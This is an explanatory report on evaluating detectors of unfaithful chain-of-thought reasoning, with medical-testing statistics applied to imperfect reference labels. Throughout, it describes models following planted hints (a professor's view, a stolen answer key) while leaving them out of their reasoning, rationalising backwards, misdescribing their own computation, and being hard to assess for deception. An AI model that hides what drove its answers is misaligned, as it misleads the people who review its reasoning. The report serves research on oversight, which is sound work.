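# Measuring the accuracy of unfaithful-reasoning detectors when the true labels are uncertain or missing

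## Unfaithful reasoning, its detectors, and how a test's accuracy is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, either because the user asked them to think step by step or because their training encouraged it. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. It often improves the answers, notably in mathematics, and it lets people such as doctors and programmers check the steps for mistakes.

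Checking the steps is of little use if they have nothing to do with how the model got its answer. Following earlier work, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a chain of thought as faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". It is unfaithful if it misrepresents that process.

An invented example shows the difficulty. A multiple-choice question asks what an $80 item costs after a shop raises the price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. Without a hint, the model writes that the price rises to $100 and then falls by a quarter to $75, and it picks option C. When someone adds to the prompt that a professor thinks the answer is B, the model writes that a rise and a cut of the same percentage cancel out, so the price returns to $80, and it picks B without mentioning the professor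 in its reasoning.

Anyone who saw only the second chain would take it for a common mistake, and it could be one. A model that relied on the cancelling argument would be wrong but faithful. Calling the chain unfaithful means claiming that the professor's remark caused the answer and the argument did not. Researchers insert such remarks, known as planted hints, on purpose, but models also misdescribe their reasoning when nothing has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup for "something near 36" plus "something near 60". When researchers asked how it had got the sum, the model described the school method of carrying digits.

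People rely on models' chains of thought. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and it classified 217 as building a method or a safety argument that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 14 of 35.

### Four families of detectors

A detector is any procedure that labels a single chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful, or scores how unfaithful it looks. Much of the earlier research examined whether chains of thought can be trusted in general. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead frames the task as a yes-or-no decision about one chain, which is closer to what someone checking a single answer needs. Existing detectors mostly belong to four families.

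Perturbation tests change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them, reworded them or replaced them with dots, and then asked for the answer again. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe one such rule for single cases, which labels a chain unfaithful if the answer stays the same when three dots replace the whole chain. These tests can mislead because a model may have several routes to one answer. Barez and colleagues mention a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", so an unchanged answer may only mean that the model used another route.

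A related family of detectors uses token probabilities. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model predicts, and the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one, so a researcher can measure a drop in the answer's probability even when the answer stays the same. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives the formula for one such score, which deletes each step in turn and averages the change in the probability of the final answer. If option B has probability 0.90 with a full two-step chain, 0.88 without the first step and 0.86 without the second, the score is (0.02 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.03. A score this low is supposed to mean that the steps had little effect on the answer.

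LLM judges are language models that read a chain of thought and give a verdict. For example, in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the question, the chain and the final answer, asked whether the chain was a causally faithful account of how the model reached that answer, and warned it not to rely on correctness alone. A judge doesn't need access to the studied model's internals, so it is the easiest detector to apply to a commercial product. But it has only the text, which can reveal very little, as the price example shows.

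A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes to tell whether a model that gave the hinted answer would have given a different one without the hint. Probes that read the activations before the model began reasoning did about as well as an LLM judge that read the whole chain of thought, and probes that read them at the end of the reasoning did better than the judge. Other internal methods are more complex. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, trace how information flows through the model's components and measure how far that differs from the written argument. All these methods require access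 to the model's internals. A probe also needs labelled examples to learn from, so uncertainty about the labels affects both its training and its scoring.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

People usually score a yes-or-no test by sorting its verdicts into a two-by-two table. Suppose a detector has checked 10,000 chains of thought, 200 of which are truly unfaithful. In this report, a "positive" is a chain that a detector or a labeller judges unfaithful.

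| | Truly unfaithful | Truly faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 (true positives) | 980 (false positives) | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 8,820 (true negatives) | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly unfaithful, here 200 of 10,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of unfaithful cases that the detector flags, here 160 of 200, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of faithful cases that the detector does not flag, here 8,820 of 9,800, or 0.90.

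These look like respectable figures. Yet of the 1,140 flags only 160 are right, about 14%. That proportion is the positive predictive value, and for somebody deciding what to do about a flag it is the number that counts. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

which here comes to 0.016 / 0.114. The false alarms win because there are 49 faithful chains for every unfaithful one, and a tenth of a very large group outnumbers four fifths of a small one. For the same reason, better sensitivity would barely help. A detector that caught all 200 unfaithful chains, with its specificity unchanged, would still be right in only 17% of its flags, while one that kept its sensitivity of 0.80 and raised its specificity to 0.99 would be right in 62%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged chains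 that really are faithful, is above 99% in the example, but that is less impressive than it sounds, since 98% of the chains were faithful to begin with.

The 2% is an assumption, and test collections usually contain a far larger share of unfaithful cases. Wang and colleagues evaluated detectors on a set of algebra problems where 81 of 354 chains were labeled unfaithful, and on a set of hinted questions where 87.5% were. On sets with these proportions, the same invented detector would be right in about 70% and 98% of its flags. Other common scores also change with prevalence. Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 89.8% in the table, but a detector that never flagged anything would score higher, at 98%. The F1 score, which Shen, Wang and colleagues use for their main comparison, combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. It would be 0.24 for the invented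 detector at 2% prevalence and 0.75 on the algebra set.

Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem because each is calculated from a single column of the table, sensitivity from the truly unfaithful cases and specificity from the truly faithful ones. *A Software Tool for Calculating the Uncertainty of Diagnostic Accuracy Measures* lists them among the measures that do not vary with prevalence. Predictive values do vary, because they are calculated from the cases that received a given test result. Treating sensitivity and specificity as constant across two collections assumes that the unfaithful cases are equally hard to identify in both, and that the faithful cases are too.

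Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It equals the flag rate among unfaithful chains minus the flag rate among faithful ones, which is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 in the example. A detector that flagged 30% of chains at random would score 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, and a negative J means the detector flags faithful chains more often than unfaithful ones. Many papers on faithfulness report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Doubling it and subtracting one gives J. When Wang and colleagues used the small model Llama-3.1-8B as a judge on the hinted questions, its balanced accuracy was 0.425, which is a J of −0.15. Their own detector, a classifier that follows activations across the model's layers, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.749 over five datasets with the model Qwen3, which is a J of about 0.50.

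Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a chain is flagged. A lower threshold catches more unfaithful chains but raises more false alarms. *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)* notes that screening programmes for life-threatening diseases often prioritise sensitivity because a missed case does so much harm. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a random unfaithful chain scores higher than a random faithful one. If three unfaithful chains have suspicion scores of 90, 70 and 40, and three faithful ones have scores of 80, 30 and 20, the unfaithful chain scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC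 is 7/9, or about 0.78.

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and real detectors can score below that. Against human labels, Angdembay and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.782 for an LLM judge and 0.349 for the step-deletion score described above. Given one faithful and one unfaithful chain, the step-deletion score, used as its designers intended, ranked the unfaithful one as more suspicious only about a third of the time. Even a detector with a good AUROC may not produce useful flags. When only 2% of chains are unfaithful, any threshold low enough to catch most of them may also produce an overwhelming number of false alarms.

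### When no perfect test exists

Calculating any of these measures requires the two middle columns of the table, which can't be filled in without the true labels. Without those labels, an investigator has only the totals on the right, which show 1,140 chains flagged and 8,860 not flagged. A perfect detector would produce these totals if 11.4% of the chains were unfaithful, but so would a detector that flagged 11.4% of them at random.

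Nobody can simply look up the true label for a chain of thought. Shen, Wang and colleagues define the task as deciding whether a chain reflects the model's internal reasoning, but concede that this reasoning is "unobservable", so no direct ground truth exists. Researchers can record every activation in an open model, but they lack a dependable way to get from billions of numerical operations, many running in parallel, to a statement such as "the professor's remark decided it". Barez and colleagues note that the finer-grained methods for doing this scale poorly, that the less compute-intensive ones give coarse or merely correlational evidence, and that interfering with a model's activations can change meaning in unintended ways. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) concludes that the existing faithfulness metrics are proxies.

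Medicine has long had this problem. To evaluate a new test, called the index test, epidemiologists compare it with a reference standard, which is the procedure whose results they treat as the truth about who has the target condition. This is normally the best procedure available. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reserves the term gold standard for a reference standard whose sensitivity and specificity are both 100%. Sometimes a gold standard exists but is too expensive or too invasive to use on everybody, or patients refuse it. In other cases, the best available procedure is sometimes wrong, or the profession has never agreed on a reference standard. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) defines a reference standard as imperfect if its sensitivity or specificity is below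 100%.

References that perfectly separate patients with a disease from those without it are rare, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, which gives ordinary reasons for the errors: an inexperienced reader misjudges a scan, the image lacks resolution, or a tissue sample misses the diseased part. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* reports that diagnosing pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae* in adults often requires a composite of several tests, including blood cultures, because no single test is sufficient. There is a large technical literature on such cases. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues counted 51 statistical methods for studies that apply the gold standard to only some of the patients, and found further groups of methods for studies that have no gold standard.

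The vocabulary of diagnostic testing applies almost unchanged to unfaithful reasoning. The chain of thought is the patient, unfaithfulness is the target condition, and the detector is the index test. The reference standard is whatever supplied the labels, such as a planted hint, a panel of human readers or another model, and any of these can mislabel a chain. The standard tally treats the reference labels as correct, so if a detector correctly flags the professor case but the reference labels it faithful, the flag counts as a false positive and the detector's measured specificity falls.

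The comparison with medical testing is weakest for the target condition, which is what the test is meant to detect. A patient's lungs either contain the pneumonia bacterium or they don't, however badly the tests perform. But two researchers can agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether to call its chain of thought unfaithful.

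## What exactly counts as unfaithful

A detector's sensitivity and specificity depend on the definition of unfaithful. Changing the definition changes the true labels of some chains of thought, while the detector's verdicts stay the same. Suppose a program flags every chain that lacks the word "professor". If unfaithful means failing to mention the professor's hint, the program may be nearly perfect. If it means failing to give the hint as a reason for the answer, the program misses every chain that mentions the professor but presents the same answer as independently reached.

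### Four conditions under one name

Barez and colleagues give four criteria for a faithful chain: each step matters to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the reasoning, the text discloses every critical cause, and the steps follow accepted standards such as logic. They call the criteria jointly necessary, but they also say the last is not strict, because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. These statements conflict if a model really relied on the mistaken cancelling argument in the price example, because the first makes its chain unfaithful while the second allows it to be faithful.

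Most detectors aim at something narrower. Four conditions often go by the name "unfaithful", and each has cases on which reasonable people would disagree.

**Omission** means that something influenced the answer and the chain doesn't mention it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava describe a case in which a model had to infer the ancient environment of an Arizona desert from fossilised wood. Without a hint, it chose "desert". With a professor's hint, it wrote that the wood showed trees had once grown there and chose "forest", without mentioning the professor. This counts as an omission even though the new argument is correct, better than the old one, and may well be how the model got from the hint to the answer.

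**Missing attribution** means that the chain doesn't present the influence as a reason for the answer, even if it mentions the influence. Suppose a professor's suggestion has changed a model's answer to B, and the model writes that the professor suggested B but that its own analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The attribution is missing because the chain presents the suggestion as incidental, but this isn't an omission because the chain does mention it. Every omission is also a missing attribution.

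**Rationalisation** means that the model settled on the answer first and then wrote steps to justify it. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4, so it was working backwards even though the text read as a forward derivation. Perturbation tests can miss this, because changing the 0.8 might well change the final answer, which would make the step look like a real part of the calculation.

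**Incompleteness** means that the chain leaves out part of what produced the answer, although what it contains may be accurate. Barez and colleagues put a model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 in this category, calling it "lossy, not false". This is debatable, because the model described carrying digits, and that description is partial rather than wrong only if its internal calculation resembled carrying closely enough.

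A definition of unfaithfulness also has to limit which omissions count. No short text can list billions of numerical operations, so if every omitted operation counted, every chain would be unfaithful. Prevalence would be 100%, and specificity would be undefined because there would be no faithful chains to calculate it from. Barez and colleagues avoid this by requiring only that a chain include the causally important factors, but someone must still decide which factors are important.

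A chain of thought can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a chain can be necessary for the answer and still leave out information from the prompt that mattered. It adds that reading a transcript can't establish necessity, because that requires changing the chain and observing the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between checking whether the written steps match the correct ones and altering a step to see whether the answer changes accordingly. An LLM judge that only reads the text can therefore detect an omission, but it can only guess whether the stated reasoning is a rationalisation.

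### Three classifiers, one set of chains

The choice of condition can change published results. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 chains of thought from 12 models in which a planted hint had switched the answer to the hinted one. Three classifiers then labelled all of them:

- A keyword search counted a chain as faithful if it matched one of 38 patterns, such as "professor suggested".
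- A pipeline ran the same search, then sent the chains without a match to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority.
- Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, judged every chain separately.

Young reports faithfulness rates of 74.4% for the keyword search, 82.6% for the pipeline and 69.7% for Sonnet. The three methods therefore classed 25.6%, 17.4% and 30.3% of chains as unfaithful.

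The ranking of the models changed too. Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest rate of unfaithful chains according to the pipeline (1.1%) but only the seventh lowest according to Sonnet (31.7%). OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical orderings. With only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.16 to 0.90.

The pipeline and Sonnet disagreed much more on some kinds of hint than on others. Besides the professor's opinion, the hints were a claim that the model had given the same answer before, an answer key in the question's metadata, a note about what an automatic grader expected, and an answer from a stolen key.

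| Hint | Chains | Flagged by both | Only by pipeline | Only by Sonnet | By neither | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 2,034 | 54 | 2 | 883 | 1,095 | 0.06 |
| Earlier answer | 650 | 152 | 52 | 267 | 179 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 310 | 297 | 151 | 773 | 0.36 |
| Stolen key | 3,232 | 235 | 141 | 432 | 2,424 | 0.35 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 318 | 230 | 313 | 1,968 | 0.42 |
| All | 10,276 | 1,069 | 722 | 2,046 | 6,439 | 0.28 |

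The last column gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Two classifiers that each leave most chains unflagged will often agree even if their verdicts are unrelated. Kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that unrelated verdicts would produce at the same flag rates, p_e:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the professor hints, the pipeline and Sonnet agreed on 1,149 of 2,034 chains, or 56.5%. The pipeline flagged 2.8% of the chains and Sonnet flagged 46.1%. If their verdicts were independent, they would agree on 0.028 × 0.461 + 0.972 × 0.539 = 53.7% of chains. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or about 0.06.

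### Is it a difference of definition or an error?

Young argues that the keyword search and Sonnet give different results because they measure different things ("construct divergence"), not because of measurement error. On this reading, the keyword search detects omission, Sonnet detects missing attribution, and both can be right.

The professor hints fit this reading well. Sonnet flagged 54 of the 56 chains that the pipeline flagged, as it should if the pipeline applies a strict definition and Sonnet a lenient one. The low kappa is misleading here because the two classifiers flagged such different numbers of chains that kappa could not have exceeded about 0.064, even if Sonnet had flagged all 56.

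The other hints fit less well. A chain can't give a hint as its reason without referring to it, so any chain that passes the strict test should also pass the lenient one. Yet Sonnet passed 722 chains that the pipeline flagged, about a quarter of the 2,768 disagreements. In each of these, the keyword search found nothing and the panel voted against the chain. According to the prompts in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, the panel and Sonnet had the same instructions, which asked whether the chain depended on the hint. The only difference was that the panel saw up to 4,000 characters of the chain and Sonnet up to 8,000. So for each of the 722 chains, either the panel or Sonnet, or both, must have been wrong or not seen the relevant passage.

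Metadata hints account for 297 of the 722. In Young's illustration, a model writes that answer D seems most consistent with "the expected format", and Sonnet classifies this as a reference to the planted answer key. That reading may be right or wrong, and Young had no human labels to check it against. For the grader hints, kappa could have reached about 0.91 at the observed flag rates but was 0.42, which was still the highest in the table. The disagreements on these hints ran in both directions, so a difference in strictness explains little of them.

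Some of the 2,046 chains that only Sonnet flagged may also be errors. If the keyword search passed a chain because it mentioned the hint, the disagreement comes from different definitions. If the panel passed it, the judges again answered the same question differently. Young's figures are too inconsistent to show how often that happened. The overall keyword rate of 74.4% implies that the panel passed about 840 chains, but the keyword rates by hint type average about 82%, which implies only about 70.

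Young also reports a significant result for every hint on McNemar's test, which checks whether two classifiers flag at different rates. This rules out chance as the explanation for the gap in rates, but a judge with a consistent bias would also produce a significant result. To tell whether the gap comes from different definitions or from classifier error, people would have to label a sample twice, once for omission and once for missing attribution, and compare each classifier with the labels for its own definition.

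The same ambiguity affects comparisons of other metrics. In a small test on one model, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* found correlations of only about 0.10 to 0.30 between its metric and existing ones. It attributed this to the metrics measuring different dimensions, but noisy measurements of a single property would also correlate weakly.

Even so, the professor hints show how much measured accuracy can depend on the definition of unfaithfulness. If Sonnet's verdicts were the true labels for missing attribution, the pipeline would have caught 54 of 937 unfaithful chains, a sensitivity of 0.06, with a specificity of 0.998. The pipeline's verdicts might have a sensitivity close to 1 if they were measured against omission instead.

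### When the chain omits the hint but still matters

Zaman and Srivastava raise a different objection to hint tests, arguing that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete without misrepresenting the rest of the reasoning. Their hint test, which required the chain to present the hint as an influence, flagged roughly 80% or more of the answer switches in three small models. They then examined the flagged chains in several other ways.

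One was the three-dots test, with the hint left in the prompt. Qwen-3-32B changed its answer in 47 of 65 flagged cases when black squares marked the hinted option in one set of science questions, whereas the smaller Gemma model changed none of its 83 answers when a professor gave the hint on another set. Where the answer changed, the written reasoning was contributing to it, which is evidence against pure rationalisation, but the reasoning still left out the hint.

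Another test used unlearning, which is further training to make the model less likely to produce a particular reasoning step. The step counted as faithful if the model's answer changed after this training when it answered without a reasoning chain. A chain counted as faithful if it had at least one such step. By this rule, 47 of 56 usable chains from Llama-3.2-3B were faithful on the professor hints in one dataset.

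Defenders of hint tests have two good replies to the unlearning result. First, the method applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without a chain, so in all 56 cases the hinted prompt alone was enough to produce the hinted answer. That is a reason to suspect rationalisation. Second, the result depends on how aggressively researchers train. In preliminary runs with Gemma on one dataset, the share of chains judged faithful rose from 3% to 100% as Zaman and Srivastava increased the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment. At the highest rate, the training also changed more than two thirds of the answers it was supposed to leave alone. They sensibly chose a rate that kept at least 95% of those answers unchanged, but the verdict on a chain still depends partly on that choice.

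#### Sampling more chains

If a model leaves out the hint because a short explanation has to be selective, sampling more explanations may produce one that includes it. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses per question and calculated a score called faithful@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k responses acknowledges the hint:

faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)].

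Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that acknowledge the hint, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 10 switched responses acknowledge the hint, faithful@1 is 0.20 and faithful@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

With the professor hint, Gemma's average score reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With metadata hints and black squares, the small models' scores barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava take rising scores as a sign of incompleteness. They also argue that if models acknowledged hints only at random, scores should have risen similarly for all three kinds of hint.

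That argument is weaker than it looks, because different rates of random acknowledgment can produce both shapes. If a model acknowledges one hint in 15% of responses and another in 0.1%, the chance of at least one acknowledgment in 16 tries is about 93% for the first and 2% for the second, so the first curve would climb steeply while the second looked flat. A high faithful@k does show that the model can acknowledge the hint. But someone checking a single chain has only that chain, and if it doesn't mention the professor, that is still an omission even if another sample would have.

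#### Following the hint's effect through the chain

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a hint into a part that passes through the written chain and a part that doesn't. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model receives question x and chain c. Write x_h for the question with the hint added and c_h for the chain that the model wrote after seeing it. Averaged over questions,

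direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.05 with the original question and chain. Adding the hint but keeping the original chain raises the probability to 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.20. If we instead leave out the hint but use the chain the model wrote when it saw the hint, the probability is 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.40.

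Zaman and Srivastava ran this analysis on chains that never mentioned the hint. For the professor hint, they found an indirect effect distinguishable from zero in every combination of the three small models and three datasets. The direct effect was usually larger with metadata hints, which give the answer away, and the indirect effect with black squares. So the chain's text did influence the answer, at least in the sense that inserting it shifted the answer.

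A rationalisation could also change the answer. If a model writes an argument for B because the prompt says a professor chose B, that argument can still lead the same model to answer B after the professor's remark is removed. The example chains in the paper also end by stating the answer, so if that sentence remained in the inserted text, the model could have copied it. An indirect effect shows that the chain influences the answer, but the chain may still argue for that answer because of a hint it doesn't mention.

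The labels in these experiments are also a problem. Zaman and Srivastava compared their LLM judge with human annotations on 100 chains and found 80% agreement. Their percentages imply that the judge flagged 75 of the 84 chains that humans considered unfaithful, but also 11 of the 16 that humans considered faithful. That is a sensitivity of 0.89, a specificity of 0.31 and a kappa of about 0.22. Flagging every chain would have given 84% agreement. They reran the dots and unlearning tests using only chains that contained no hint words and found similar results, so the judge's errors probably don't explain the disagreement between metrics.

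Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is useful for checking whether a model reports a known influence. The other metrics measure something else, so they don't overturn the hint test's results for someone who cares about omission. Barez and colleagues say that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but that any notable amount is still dangerous. That is a reason to keep looking for omissions, but not to treat every omission as a rationalisation.

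### Does a label require knowing what the model believes?

Researchers who build detectors for deception face a harder version of this problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks the labelled examples it needs. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Testing a detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest.
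2. The deception that most needs detecting is strategic, meaning that a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something.
3. Whether an output is strategically deceptive depends on what the model believes and what it wants.
4. Observers infer beliefs from actions by assuming certain goals, and goals from actions by assuming certain beliefs. With language models, they are often unsure of both.
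5. Existing test cases don't remove this uncertainty, so people can't confidently label them, and nobody can yet show that a detector works on strategic deception.

The argument linking deception to beliefs and goals relies on a comparison with animals. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. To tell which kind of deception a model is using, an investigator has to ask how its behaviour would change if the target's beliefs changed.

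An animal's likely goals are familiar, such as finding food or escaping, but language models have no comparably obvious drives, and their apparent beliefs shift with the prompt. In a conversation, their only actions are what they write, so often no other behavior can contradict their words. Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK, a set of prompts for testing honesty, in which the model plays a secret service agent questioned by the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, denied the breach but also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing fiction. In another test, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and had trouble getting it to drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case it wasn't lying.

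They think these difficulties can be overcome, and they suggest studying models that act in complex environments, where a model's actions can contradict its statements.

The need for confidently labelled examples applies equally to unfaithfulness. The claims about beliefs and goals mostly don't apply, because a chain can misrepresent how a model reached its answer without anyone intending it to, just as an opossum playing dead misleads without a plan. To label an omission, a researcher needs to know whether the hint changed the answer and whether the chain mentions the hint. This doesn't require a theory of what the model wants, so researchers can label even a role-playing model's chain this way.

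However, one workaround for labeling deception doesn't work for unfaithfulness. Smith and colleagues consider it sound, for current models, to label an output as deceptive when the model openly states an intent to deceive in its chain of thought, although this misses any deception that the model doesn't put into words. With unfaithfulness, the chain of thought is itself being tested. If the model openly states there that the professor's hint decided the answer, it hasn't omitted the hint, so omissions occur only in chains without such a statement.

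Judging rationalisation and incompleteness also involves some uncertainty, though of a different kind. If a model gives option B a probability of 60% before it starts reasoning and 95% afterwards, someone has to decide whether it had already settled on B. Someone also has to decide which omitted causes are important. Researchers can define and publish thresholds for these decisions, but they can't settle by definition whether a model meant to mislead. If a detector is supposed to catch deliberate concealment, intent becomes part of the target condition, and the argument of Smith and colleagues applies in full.

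## How errors in the reference labels distort measured accuracy

Even after researchers agree on a definition of unfaithfulness, some of their labels will be wrong. Suppose they want to detect omissions and have 1,000 chains of thought, 200 of which truly omit something that influenced the answer. Their detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, but they don't know that. To estimate these values, they compare the detector's outputs with labels from a panel of readers. The panel has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, but the researchers assume its labels are all correct.

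Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calls the resulting figures "apparent" sensitivity and specificity because they measure agreement with the reference rather than with the truth. The gap between the apparent and true figures depends largely on whether the detector and the panel make mistakes on the same chains.

### When the mistakes are unrelated

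Two tests are conditionally independent if their errors are unrelated once the true label is fixed. Write T for "the detector flags the chain", R for "the reference labels it unfaithful" and D for the true label. Then, for both values of D,

P(T and R | D) = P(T | D) × P(R | D).

The detector and the panel will still agree more often than chance over the whole collection, because both are correlated with the true labels. Conditional independence requires only that the detector flag 80% of the unfaithful chains that the panel caught and 80% of those it missed. Likewise, it must flag 10% of the faithful chains that the panel labelled correctly and 10% of those it mislabelled.

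| True status | Panel's label | Chains | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | Unfaithful | 140 | 112 | 28 |
| Unfaithful | Faithful | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Faithful | Unfaithful | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Faithful | Faithful | 760 | 76 | 684 |

The researchers can't see the first column, so they sort the chains by the panel's label. The panel labelled 180 chains unfaithful, and the detector flagged 116 of them, so its apparent sensitivity is 0.64. The panel labelled the other 820 faithful, and the detector left 696 of them unflagged, so its apparent specificity is 0.85.

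Sherwin derives the general formulas. With prevalence π, detector accuracy Se and Sp, and reference accuracy Se_R and Sp_R,

apparent sensitivity = [π × Se_R × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_R) × (1 − Sp)] / [π × Se_R + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_R)],

apparent specificity = [π × (1 − Se_R) × (1 − Se) + (1 − π) × Sp_R × Sp] / [π × (1 − Se_R) + (1 − π) × Sp_R].

Apparent sensitivity is therefore a weighted average of the rates at which the detector flags truly unfaithful and truly faithful chains. Of the 180 chains that the panel labelled unfaithful, 78% really were, and the detector flagged 80% of those. The other 22% were faithful, and it flagged only 10% of them. As long as a detector flags unfaithful chains more often than faithful ones, these labelling errors can only lower its apparent sensitivity and specificity.

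A perfect detector would score only 0.78 and 0.93 against this panel. A detector that copied the panel's verdicts, including the mistakes, would score 1.00 on both measures, although its true scores would be 0.70 and 0.95.

The distortion also changes with prevalence, even if the detector and the panel stay the same. The table below uses the 2% prevalence from the earlier example of 10,000 chains, the 20% used here, and the 87.5% in the hinted questions on which Wang and colleagues tested detectors.

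| Prevalence | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 87.5% | 0.79 | 0.42 |

When unfaithful chains are rare, the panel's few false alarms outnumber its correct detections, and the detector is penalized for not repeating those errors. When unfaithful chains are common, the panel's misses make up much of the "faithful" group, and the detector's correct flags there count as false alarms. Apparent sensitivity and specificity therefore vary with prevalence, unlike the true values, which are usually preferred because they don't.

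This kind of bias can lead people to reject a good test. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) describes an antibody test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Researchers discarded the test because its specificity was only 73.1% when they treated bacterial culture as the truth. Lim and colleagues reanalysed the data with latent class models, which don't assume that any one test is perfect. They estimated that culture caught only about 62% of infections and that the antibody test's specificity was about 95%, so many of its apparent false positives were probably real infections that culture had missed.

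### When the mistakes coincide

Now suppose the detector and the panel share as many errors as their error rates allow. The panel misses 60 unfaithful chains, including all 40 that the detector misses. The panel also mislabels 40 faithful chains as unfaithful, and all 40 are among the detector's 80 false alarms. The detector therefore flags all 180 chains that the panel labelled unfaithful and leaves 760 of the other 820 unflagged. Its apparent accuracy is 1.00 on unfaithful chains and 0.93 on faithful ones, even though its true accuracy is still 0.80 and 0.90.

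If the two instead shared as few mistakes as possible, the figures would be 0.56 and 0.83. Halfway between independent and fully shared mistakes, the biases roughly cancel, and the apparent figures of 0.82 and 0.89 are close to the true values only by coincidence.

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* notes that when a classifier and its reference rely on the same phenomenon, their errors often can't be assumed to be independent. For example, manufacturers compare rapid COVID-19 tests with PCR, a laboratory test that looks for the virus's genetic material, usually on a swab from the same part of the body. If there is no virus at that spot, both tests are likely to miss the infection. In its final data, one widely used rapid test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections. Obradović assumed that PCR catches 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, and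 estimated that the rapid test actually missed between 20% and 23.9%. Under those assumptions, independent errors would have left the figure at 15.4%, so the higher estimate suggests that the two tests miss some of the same infections.

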